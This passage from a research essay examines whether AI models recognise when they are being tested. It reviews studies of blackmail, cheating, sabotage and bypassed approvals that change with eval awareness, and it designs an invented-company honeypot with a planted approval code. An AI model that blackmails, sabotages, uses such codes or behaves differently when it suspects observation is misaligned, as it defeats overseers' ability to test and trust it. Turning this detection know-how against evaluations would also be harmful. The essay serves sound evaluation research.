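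That is a reasonable defence of a claim that something can happen, but it doesn't help estimate how often. To estimate that, researchers would have to keep the threat and the secret but bury them in ordinary mail, and then separately add a colleague the agent could ask for help. Later work on more realistic tests comes close to the second change.

### What the model said and what it did

In one version of the study, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider in its written reasoning whether the scenario was real or a test. The model used blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it said the scenario was a test.

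The figures do not show whether the model behaved well because it thought someone was watching, since the researchers did not assign runs to the two groups. The grouping depended on what the model wrote in each run. Examining the emails closely might have made it more likely both to call the situation a test and to decide against blackmail. The figures do count against the idea that the model called the situation a test as an excuse for behaving badly, because it should then have blackmailed more often in those runs.

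Whatever the cause, a gap this large makes the overall blackmail rate hard to interpret. Suppose a model states in every run that the situation is either a test or real, and blackmails at these two rates. If it calls the situation a test in 20 percent of runs, its overall rate is 45 percent. If a later version does so in 80 percent of runs, the rate falls to 16 percent, even though that version is just as likely to blackmail someone when it states that the situation is real.

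### How well models recognise a test

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models whether 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from tests or real use. The models' best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work, according to a summary in *EvalDetectBench* by Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026). A simple human baseline scored higher overall, at 0.92.

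The score, called AUROC, is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Apart from how ties are handled, this is the same as the Columbia group's believability test. The agent tests of 2025 were very poor decoys by that standard, under which a perfect fake would score 0.5.

Li and colleagues repeated the measurement in 2026 with 746 transcripts and 12 models. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model developers scored highest in its family. The top score, from Claude Opus 4.6, is close to the earlier human score, but the transcripts were different, so this doesn't show that models have nearly caught up with people.

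They also found that such scores depend partly on which model wrote the "real" transcripts. In one experiment, six models each judged real-use transcripts generated by all six, and every judge rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. The identity of the model that generated a transcript explained 11.25 percent of the variation in the verdicts, when it should have explained none. A tester who compares invented sessions with real ones from another model may therefore be measuring differences in style. Scores also depend on how the question is worded, and a fixed set of questions chosen because it worked well on one model understated other models' ability by up to 0.08.

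A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on awareness. Counting how often models mention a test gives a lower limit, since a model may recognise one without mentioning it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 adds two measurements of the model's internal activity to look for awareness of being tested that the model doesn't express. One compares that activity with patterns that appear when a prompt is about testing or monitoring. The other uses a second program to translate the activity into words and counts how often the translation refers to a test. The researchers also asked the model afterwards how likely it was that each session had been artificial.

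All three measures rose as scenarios became more suspicious, which suggests that they detect something real, but they agreed only weakly. In test sessions built from employees' real coding sessions, the internal patterns looked much the same as in real use, while the other two measures were markedly higher. Someone who had checked only the internal patterns would have thought the tests were nearly indistinguishable from real use.

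Other reports suggest that models are becoming more aware of being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion significantly more often than earlier models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 goes further and reports the share of transcripts in which awareness of a test appears to have shaped a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives that share as 43 percent, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that the figure doesn't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. A model that became more cautious in those transcripts would get the same score as one that became more reckless.

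### Does suspicion change behaviour?

The simplest experiment is to tell the model that it is in a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, report that researchers at OpenAI tried this on agents that ran into warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. It did not significantly change how well the agents did. Telling them what the test was for had a large effect, raising their success rate when the stated purpose was correct and lowering it when it was wrong.

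This may explain why, in the same work, all six models did worse in the tests than in comparable situations in real use. The result is surprising because one might expect models to behave better when tested. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the tests' purpose wrongly. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning it would heed in real work.

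*SayDo* (2026), a robot-control test, contains an example of such reasoning. One model noted that it was in a simulation and that the "correct" response might be to refuse a hazardous instruction to pour a liquid. It then guessed that the test probably required pouring the liquid, and poured it. Across the test, 24 percent of the episodes in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash voiced suspicion were unsafe, compared with 39 percent of the others. Like the blackmail figures, these compare groups defined by the model's own behavior rather than by random assignment.

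An experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) seems at first to contradict the OpenAI result. It placed Claude models in an environment with a planted opportunity to cheat. In one of two conditions, the prompt began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, falling from 57 to 53 percent.

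But this line both announces a test and gives its purpose, and the purpose is what mattered in the OpenAI experiment. Separating the two would require a third version that mentioned a benchmark but not behaviour. The result also comes from a single environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Fable 5.2 cheated very little on most of the planted opportunities in the wider benchmark, but it did cheat on a programming task whose scoring had flaws that nobody had planted. Although this was only one task, it suggests a problem with planting temptations in invented files. A low rate of misbehaviour may mean that the model is honest, or that it has learned to recognise planted temptations.

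Researchers have also altered what the model writes while it reasons. According to a talk published by FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, removing passages about being tested made covert misbehaviour more common, while inserting such passages from the model's reasoning in other runs made it less common. This is better evidence than the blackmail comparison because the researchers chose which runs to change. But a passage about being tested often includes a guess at what the tester wants to see, and that guess may cause much of the change in behaviour.

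Anthropic researchers tried to suppress Mythos 5's awareness of being tested. They chose 200 scenarios, favouring those in which models often mentioned tests, and weakened three of the model's internal patterns one at a time. One pattern was derived from descriptions of an agent that behaves differently when observed. Weakening it made the model mention tests less and misbehave somewhat more. The model became more likely to accept authorisation it couldn't verify and to bypass approval steps. Weakening the other two had smaller and less consistent effects.

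I would be cautious about the size of that effect.

 

Weakening unrelated patterns, such as the difference between a train arriving and leaving, changed misbehaviour by similar or smaller amounts, so some of the increase may come from disturbing the model in any way. A pattern's effect also differs between models. The pattern with the clearest effect in an earlier Claude system card, quoted in a thread by Ivanov, made almost no difference in Mythos 5.

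In the transcripts with the largest changes, the model often still noticed the problem in its reasoning, then went ahead or left the problem out of its answer. Anthropic suggests that awareness of a test may contribute more to acting on a concern than to noticing it. If so, a tester who reads only the reasoning could mistake a model that recognises a danger for one that will avoid it.

### Making the tests more realistic

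Instead of altering the model, researchers can improve the fakes. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, did this for tests in which one AI model invents the whole situation, including the user's messages and the contents of any files, while another model responds. Before each invented message is sent, a copy of the model under test explains what makes it look artificial. The inventing model then revises the message, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. In the main experiment, every message had four drafts, and each draft went through two rounds of criticism and revision.

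Researchers measured realism by showing the tested model a test transcript and a real one and asking which was more realistic. The model would pick a perfect fake half the time.

| Model | Test judged more realistic, before | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

Even after revision, GPT-5.5 picked out the real transcript 94 percent of the time. An agent in a test has no real transcript for comparison, so it would probably spot a fake less often. But a copy of GPT-5.5 also guided the revisions, which may have made the results look better than they were.

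Models could still recognise tests long after they stopped mentioning them. In a variant with 11 rounds of revision, Claude Opus 4.7's average score for voiced suspicion fell from 19 to below 1 on a 100-point scale, but the model still picked out the real transcript in 89 percent of pairs. A tester who judged realism by the model's silence would have greatly overestimated it.

The revisions also increased misbehaviour in the two Claude models and Gemini but decreased it in GPT-5.5. In the original tests, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. This happened when it found documented wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to stand down and had nobody to turn to. The revised tests never combined these conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the organisation instead. This supports the complaint about *Agentic Misalignment* that a scenario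 that offers no alternatives can produce behaviour that a more ordinary situation would not.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, did worse on the revised tests. The harm in the original tests tended to be explicit, and the model refused. When the revised tests placed the same kind of harm inside routine work, the model often went along with it, sometimes after identifying the problem in its own reasoning. A contrived test can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

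A related project, *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026), found only the reassuring effect when it tested Google's Gemini agents for sabotage. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that the measured rate fell close to zero when the surroundings were more realistic and there were fewer nudges towards misbehaviour. Taking out a nudge removes both a reason to misbehave and a sign of a test, so the drop doesn't show the effect of realism alone.

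Making a test more realistic can also draw it away from what it is meant to measure. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tests for GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 for keeping to their original purpose before revision and 0.73 after, because the copy's criticisms often steered them towards ordinary work. Makers of fake technical documents face a similar trade-off between realism and purpose.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran the tested models inside the real software that programmers use, such as Claude Code, and let the inventing model control what came through it. On coding tests, this raised Sonnet 4.6's score from 9 to 21 percent, but it did little for Opus 4.8 and did not reduce voiced suspicion. Combining this method with the revisions worked best. They then took the opening requests from 50 real programming sessions and had the inventing model simulate the rest. Although these tasks were genuine, Sonnet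 4.6 and Opus 4.8 both scored below 20 percent with either method alone, so something in the simulated surroundings was still revealing that these were tests.

Britain's AI Security Institute argues in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that some tasks will look suspicious however well the tester designs the surroundings, because many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do. Anthropic replies that a model might also be suspicious of an equally strange situation in real life, in which case the test would still predict its behaviour. It concedes that it can't check this without records of real situations with similar stakes.

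OpenAI avoids fabricating much of the test material by starting from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the company's researchers remove identifying details from recent conversations with users, keep the beginning of each one and have a new model continue it. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that this brings the model's awareness of testing close to the level in real traffic. But the method can only reproduce situations that resemble something users have already done, and few companies will have a record of an agent learning both that it will be shut down and that an executive is having an affair.

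## Applying decoy methods to an invented company: a worked example

If no company has records of the situation a tester wants to study, someone has to invent the files. Decoy research offers ways to check these files before an agent sees them, and a few researchers have begun to connect decoy research with agent testing.

### Honeypots for AI models

In *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, researchers at Google DeepMind say they took the idea of a honeypot from computer security. Their honeypots give a model an opportunity to pursue a hidden aim, for example by weakening a safety monitor. A well-behaved model would have no reason to take that opportunity. Spitzner similarly required that nobody have an authorised use for a honeytoken.

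In one of these tests, the model reviews changes to a program that watches models like itself for scheming, meaning covert action against their developers. The researchers used real code from Google's safety research and planted no weaknesses in it. No Gemini model schemed without extra prompting. To check that the tests could catch a schemer, the researchers prompted a model to pursue a hidden goal, and it then schemed more often in every test.

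*AutoHoney* describes a program that generates honeypots of this kind, which its developers tried in four working codebases. *Hacking the Hackers* takes a security approach, but its models play attackers, so its results show whether bait works on them, not whether they would betray an employer.

These projects use the idea of bait but not decoy research's methods for measuring it. The paired comparisons in the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* and the work of Ahlqvist and colleagues come close to the believability test of Bowen and colleagues, but neither paper cites any research on decoys. The example below also applies the other decoy properties. It is inferred from the two literatures and is not a published method.

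### Forty files

Suppose the invented firm rents out refrigerated warehouse space and employs 30 people. An AI agent in its accounts department has to pay 12 supplier invoices by Friday. The agent's folder holds the invoices, nine emails, six sets of minutes, five spreadsheets, four contracts, three staff notices and a handover note from a clerk who has left.

One invoice is for more than £5,000, so the finance manager must approve the payment, but the manager is away until Monday. The handover note contains the manager's approval code, which the clerk used to borrow. The test measures whether the agent uses the code. The agent can instead act honestly by leaving the payment pending and emailing the manager's deputy.

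| Property | Measurement | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Believability | How often a judge picks out the invented folder from a pair | 50% |
| Variability | Phrases shared with other invented firms | Phrases that real firms share |
| Consistent metadata | Contradictions between dates, people and amounts | Contradictions in 40 real files |
| Conspicuousness | Share of runs in which the agent opens the note | 100%, if every run is to count |
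| Enticingness | How often separate copies of the model name the note as useful for getting round the limit | The same note without the code |
| Suspicion | How often other copies name the note as planted | A real handover note |
| Non-interference | Share of runs in which the agent can do its job with the code removed | 100% |

### Comparing the folder with a real one

The believability test requires a similar folder from a real firm, with identifying details removed. The tester could start with the prompt from *Fence* (2026), a project on small language models that act as safety filters. The prompt gives the judging model a real and a synthetic sample in random order and instructs it to choose at random if they look equally real.

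Under the prompt, the judge also may not treat errors or most inconsistencies with the context as evidence of a fake, because real data contains them too. That is true, but the tester should drop this rule here, since an agent at work can notice that two files disagree.

The judge should be at least as capable as the agent under test. When Ahlqvist and colleagues had three Claude models compare unrevised tests with real transcripts, the small Haiku 4.5 rated the test as more realistic 66 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 percent for Opus 4.7. A tester who relied on Haiku would have concluded that the tests were already realistic enough.

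It would also help to run the comparison with and without the handover note. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* did something similar by having an AI model re-create ordinary programming tasks from the institute's own work. The best judging model could tell the re-creations from the real sessions only 62 percent of the time, and most did worse than chance. But when the same software simulated opportunities to sabotage safety research, the models recognised the tests much more often and frequently mentioned the high stakes.

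*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports a similar pattern in agentic misalignment scenarios, where awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario was. If a judge spots the invented folder 55 percent of the time without the note and 80 percent with it, more work on the invoices won't help much. The tester needs a more plausible reason for the code to be there.

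### Phrases, plots and contradictions

One firm is not enough for a general result, so the tester might generate 20. A program can list every five-word phrase that appears in at least two of the 20 folders, then remove phrases, such as "please find attached the invoice", that also appear in real company files. The remaining phrases could identify the generator. The tester should also search for repeated names, because a model that invents 20 firms may give the finance manager the same name in eight of them.

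In the Columbia group's variability test, the attacker has seen every earlier decoy. A model trained on published test scenarios would be in a similar position, so a phrase that seems harmless in one folder could help it recognize a later folder as fake.

A phrase search will miss some kinds of repetition. According to *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs*, editing test scenarios made them seem only modestly more realistic to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because deeper cues of style and structure remained. If all 20 firms have an absent manager, a Friday deadline and a stray password, a model could recognise the plot even if no two folders share a sentence. The tester should also list each scenario's plot elements and vary them.

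The metadata checks are the same as for any fake folder, such as whether anyone edited a file before joining the firm. With only 40 files, a program can also check all 780 pairs of files for contradictions. If each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a contradiction, the folder has a 54 percent chance of containing at least one. Doubling the number of files makes 3,160 pairs and raises the chance to 96 percent. The aim is to have about as many contradictions as a real folder, and none that would be impossible in a real firm.

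### Temptation and suspicion

The tester can't judge how tempting the code is from how often the agent uses it, because that is the behaviour under study. If the agent never uses the code, it may be honest, or it may not have seen how the code would help. The tester could separate these explanations by adapting Honeyquest's two kinds of mark. The tester gives the folder to fresh copies of the model, asks some which file would help a clerk get round the payment limit, and asks others which file, if any, looks planted. None of these copies should take part in the main test, because the questions would make them suspicious.

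A copy choosing one file at random would pick the handover note 2.5 percent of the time. Copies would pick good bait far more often than that when asked about usefulness, but no more often than a real handover note when asked about planting. This may be achievable because the code has an ordinary reason to be in the note, as passwords do in a Linux user's command history.

Google DeepMind's check with a hidden goal is also worth copying. If a model secretly instructed to pay every invoice by any means still doesn't use the code, the note isn't working as bait, and an honest-looking result from an ordinary model would be weak evidence that the model is honest.

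The tester also needs to know whether the agent saw the code. If the agent opens the note in 30 percent of runs and uses the code in 6 percent of all runs, it uses the code in 20 percent of the runs in which it had the chance. The tester could avoid most of this problem by making the note part of the job, for instance by putting a supplier's new bank details in it.

### No real files to vouch for the fakes

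Most of these measurements carry over easily from security, but differences between the two situations affect what the results mean. A honeyfile sits among genuine files, while all 40 files in the invented folder are fake, so every file the agent opens to check the note is another chance to find a mistake.

Confusing the owners is less of a problem, because an invented company has none, and the tester can keep a list of everything planted. Non-interference still requires that an honest agent be able to do its job without using the bait, or the test will penalize it for being competent.

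An intruder who suspects a trap and leaves has done what the defender wanted, but an agent that suspects a test may spoil the result by scheming more or less than it otherwise would. In *AutoHoney*, awareness of the test usually reduced scheming, though some models took the bait anyway. The Google DeepMind researchers found that Gemini was more likely to scheme when it assumed they were testing its ability to scheme.

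### How small clues add up

The agent in this test has to open the note, run into the payment limit and decide what to do, all while believing the firm is real. By then it may have read all 40 files, and if each contains a weak clue that the firm is invented, the clues together may be enough to convince it.

Signal detection theory, which studies how observers tell signals from noise, provides a way to calculate this. Its measure d′ is the difference between two averages divided by the spread within each group. Suppose someone scores memos for blandness, and real ones average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, while invented ones average 55 with the same spread. Then d′ is 5/20, or 0.25. In a paired test, the judge is right with probability

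Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a d′ of 0.25 this is 57 percent, which would look like a good result for any single decoy.

Now suppose the judge adds up the scores of all 40 files. The difference between the averages grows 40 times, but the spread grows only √40 times, or about 6.3, because random variations partly cancel out. As Jones (2016), in *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory*, explains, d′ therefore grows with the square root of the number of independent clues:

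0.25 × √40 = 1.58

A judge comparing the whole folder with a real one would be right 87 percent of the time.

That calculation treats the files as independent, but some real firms write blandly in everything. Forty bland memos may then show only that the firm is bland. If ρ is the correlation between the scores of any two files from the same firm, extending Jones's formula for two clues to N gives

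d′ × √(N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

With 40 files and a correlation of 0.1, d′ is 0.71 instead of 1.58. This table gives the judge's accuracy in a paired test:

| Files read | Independent | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| 5 | 65% | 63% | 61% |
| 10 | 71% | 66% | 61% |
| 40 | 87% | 69% | 62% |

At a correlation of 0.1, accuracy never rises above 71 percent, however many files the judge reads. A tester could estimate the correlation by running the paired test with 1, 5, 10 and 40 files and finding the column that best matches the results.

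Correlation helps the tester only if real firms repeat the same features. If all 40 invented files end with a tidy list of next steps, and real firms' files vary, the repetition is a clue that the formula leaves out. *Signal detection under multiple observations* (Hussain and Bennett, 2026) treats separately the case in which observers don't know the signal at first but it stays the same across observations. An agent that notices the same ending in three memos knows what to look for in the fourth, so its accuracy could rise faster than the table suggests.

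Clues also differ in strength. Sorkin and Dai (1993), in *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*, show that the best possible combined performance depends on the number of detectors, their correlation, and how their sensitivity varies. If one file had a d′ of 2 and the other 39 were perfect, a judge who knew which file to check would succeed 92 percent of the time. That is worse for the tester than 40 slightly flawed files, so it makes sense to fix the worst file first.

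### What the calculation leaves out

The 87 percent figure assumes a judge who combines clues perfectly. According to Jones, people come close to the square-root rule with up to five observations but do worse than it predicts with seven. Nobody seems to have measured how well AI models combine clues when reading company files.

The nearest evidence comes from Ahlqvist and colleagues, who also used their extra computing power to run tests with several branches and pick the most realistic branch. For Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the chosen branches seemed no more realistic than ordinary tests. The researchers suggest this could be because the branches were three to five times as long on average. That fits the idea that clues accumulate, but the researchers didn't vary length on its own.

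An agent in a test also has no real folder to compare with the invented one. If there were equal numbers of real and invented folders, the same d′ of 1.58 would let it classify a single folder correctly 79 percent of the time.

Checking files one at a time is still a poor way to approve a folder. To keep a judge's accuracy on a folder of 40 independent files down to 60 percent, the judge's accuracy on each file alone would have to be no more than 51.6 percent. Detecting an advantage that small would take about 6,000 judgements, by the sample-size formula used earlier for Bowen's panels. Testing whole folders takes far fewer judgements and is closer to what the agent sees.

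The tester could also let the agent read fewer files. With ten independent files, the judge's accuracy falls to 71 percent. But the code and the payment limit are much closer together, which was also the complaint about the emails in Anthropic's blackmail experiment. Hiding the code among more invented files makes it less obvious but adds clues that the firm is fake.

Using real files for most of the folder would ease this conflict. If 30 of the 40 files were genuine and the judge weighed all of them equally, accuracy would be only 61 percent. The invented files would be hidden among real ones, as decoys normally are. But a firm would have to agree to share the genuine files, and the tester would have to change names and amounts throughout without introducing contradictions.

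### Bait that changes the result

A defender can make a honeytoken as tempting as possible, as long as it doesn't look suspicious, because anyone who uses it is doing something wrong. But in a test of an agent, making the bait more tempting changes what the test measures.

In one simulated scenario from Google DeepMind's researchers, Gemini summarised a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing the model, and sabotaged the work in 6.2 percent of runs. When an automated investigator removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights, the rate fell to 0.2 percent. *AutoHoney* likewise reports that the intensity of the threat strongly predicted scheming in models that had been given a goal, while urgency had little effect. In the cold-storage firm, moving the deadline might therefore matter less than adding a memo saying that the agent will be replaced if a supplier complains.

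Even the background files can change behaviour. *ANCHOR* (2026) uses one AI model to audit another that works with files and office software. The auditor has three tools for making scenarios more realistic, including one that invents vendor emails, expense reports, HR documents and meeting notes. With these tools, the average risk score rose only from 82.1 to 85.9, but the harm score fell from 98.6 to 88.2 and the score for catastrophic risk rose from 65.7 to 83.7.

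The developers attribute the rise to the agent producing more complete and usable work when it had a realistic context. So details meant to make a firm believable can also give the agent more to misuse. Because the tools were added at the same time as the files, the scores don't show how much of the change came from the files.

A single misuse rate for the cold-storage firm would therefore mean little. A tester could run the same folder with several strengths of bait, from a note that mentions the code to one that says everybody uses it, and report the rate for each. The tester would also need to measure temptation and suspicion again for each version, because stronger bait may look more like a trap.

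Running only the strongest version is tempting because it saves money. At a misuse rate of 6.2 percent, 50 runs have a 96 percent chance of producing at least one case. At 0.2 percent, the chance is about 10 percent, and even 500 runs would produce no cases more than a third of the time.
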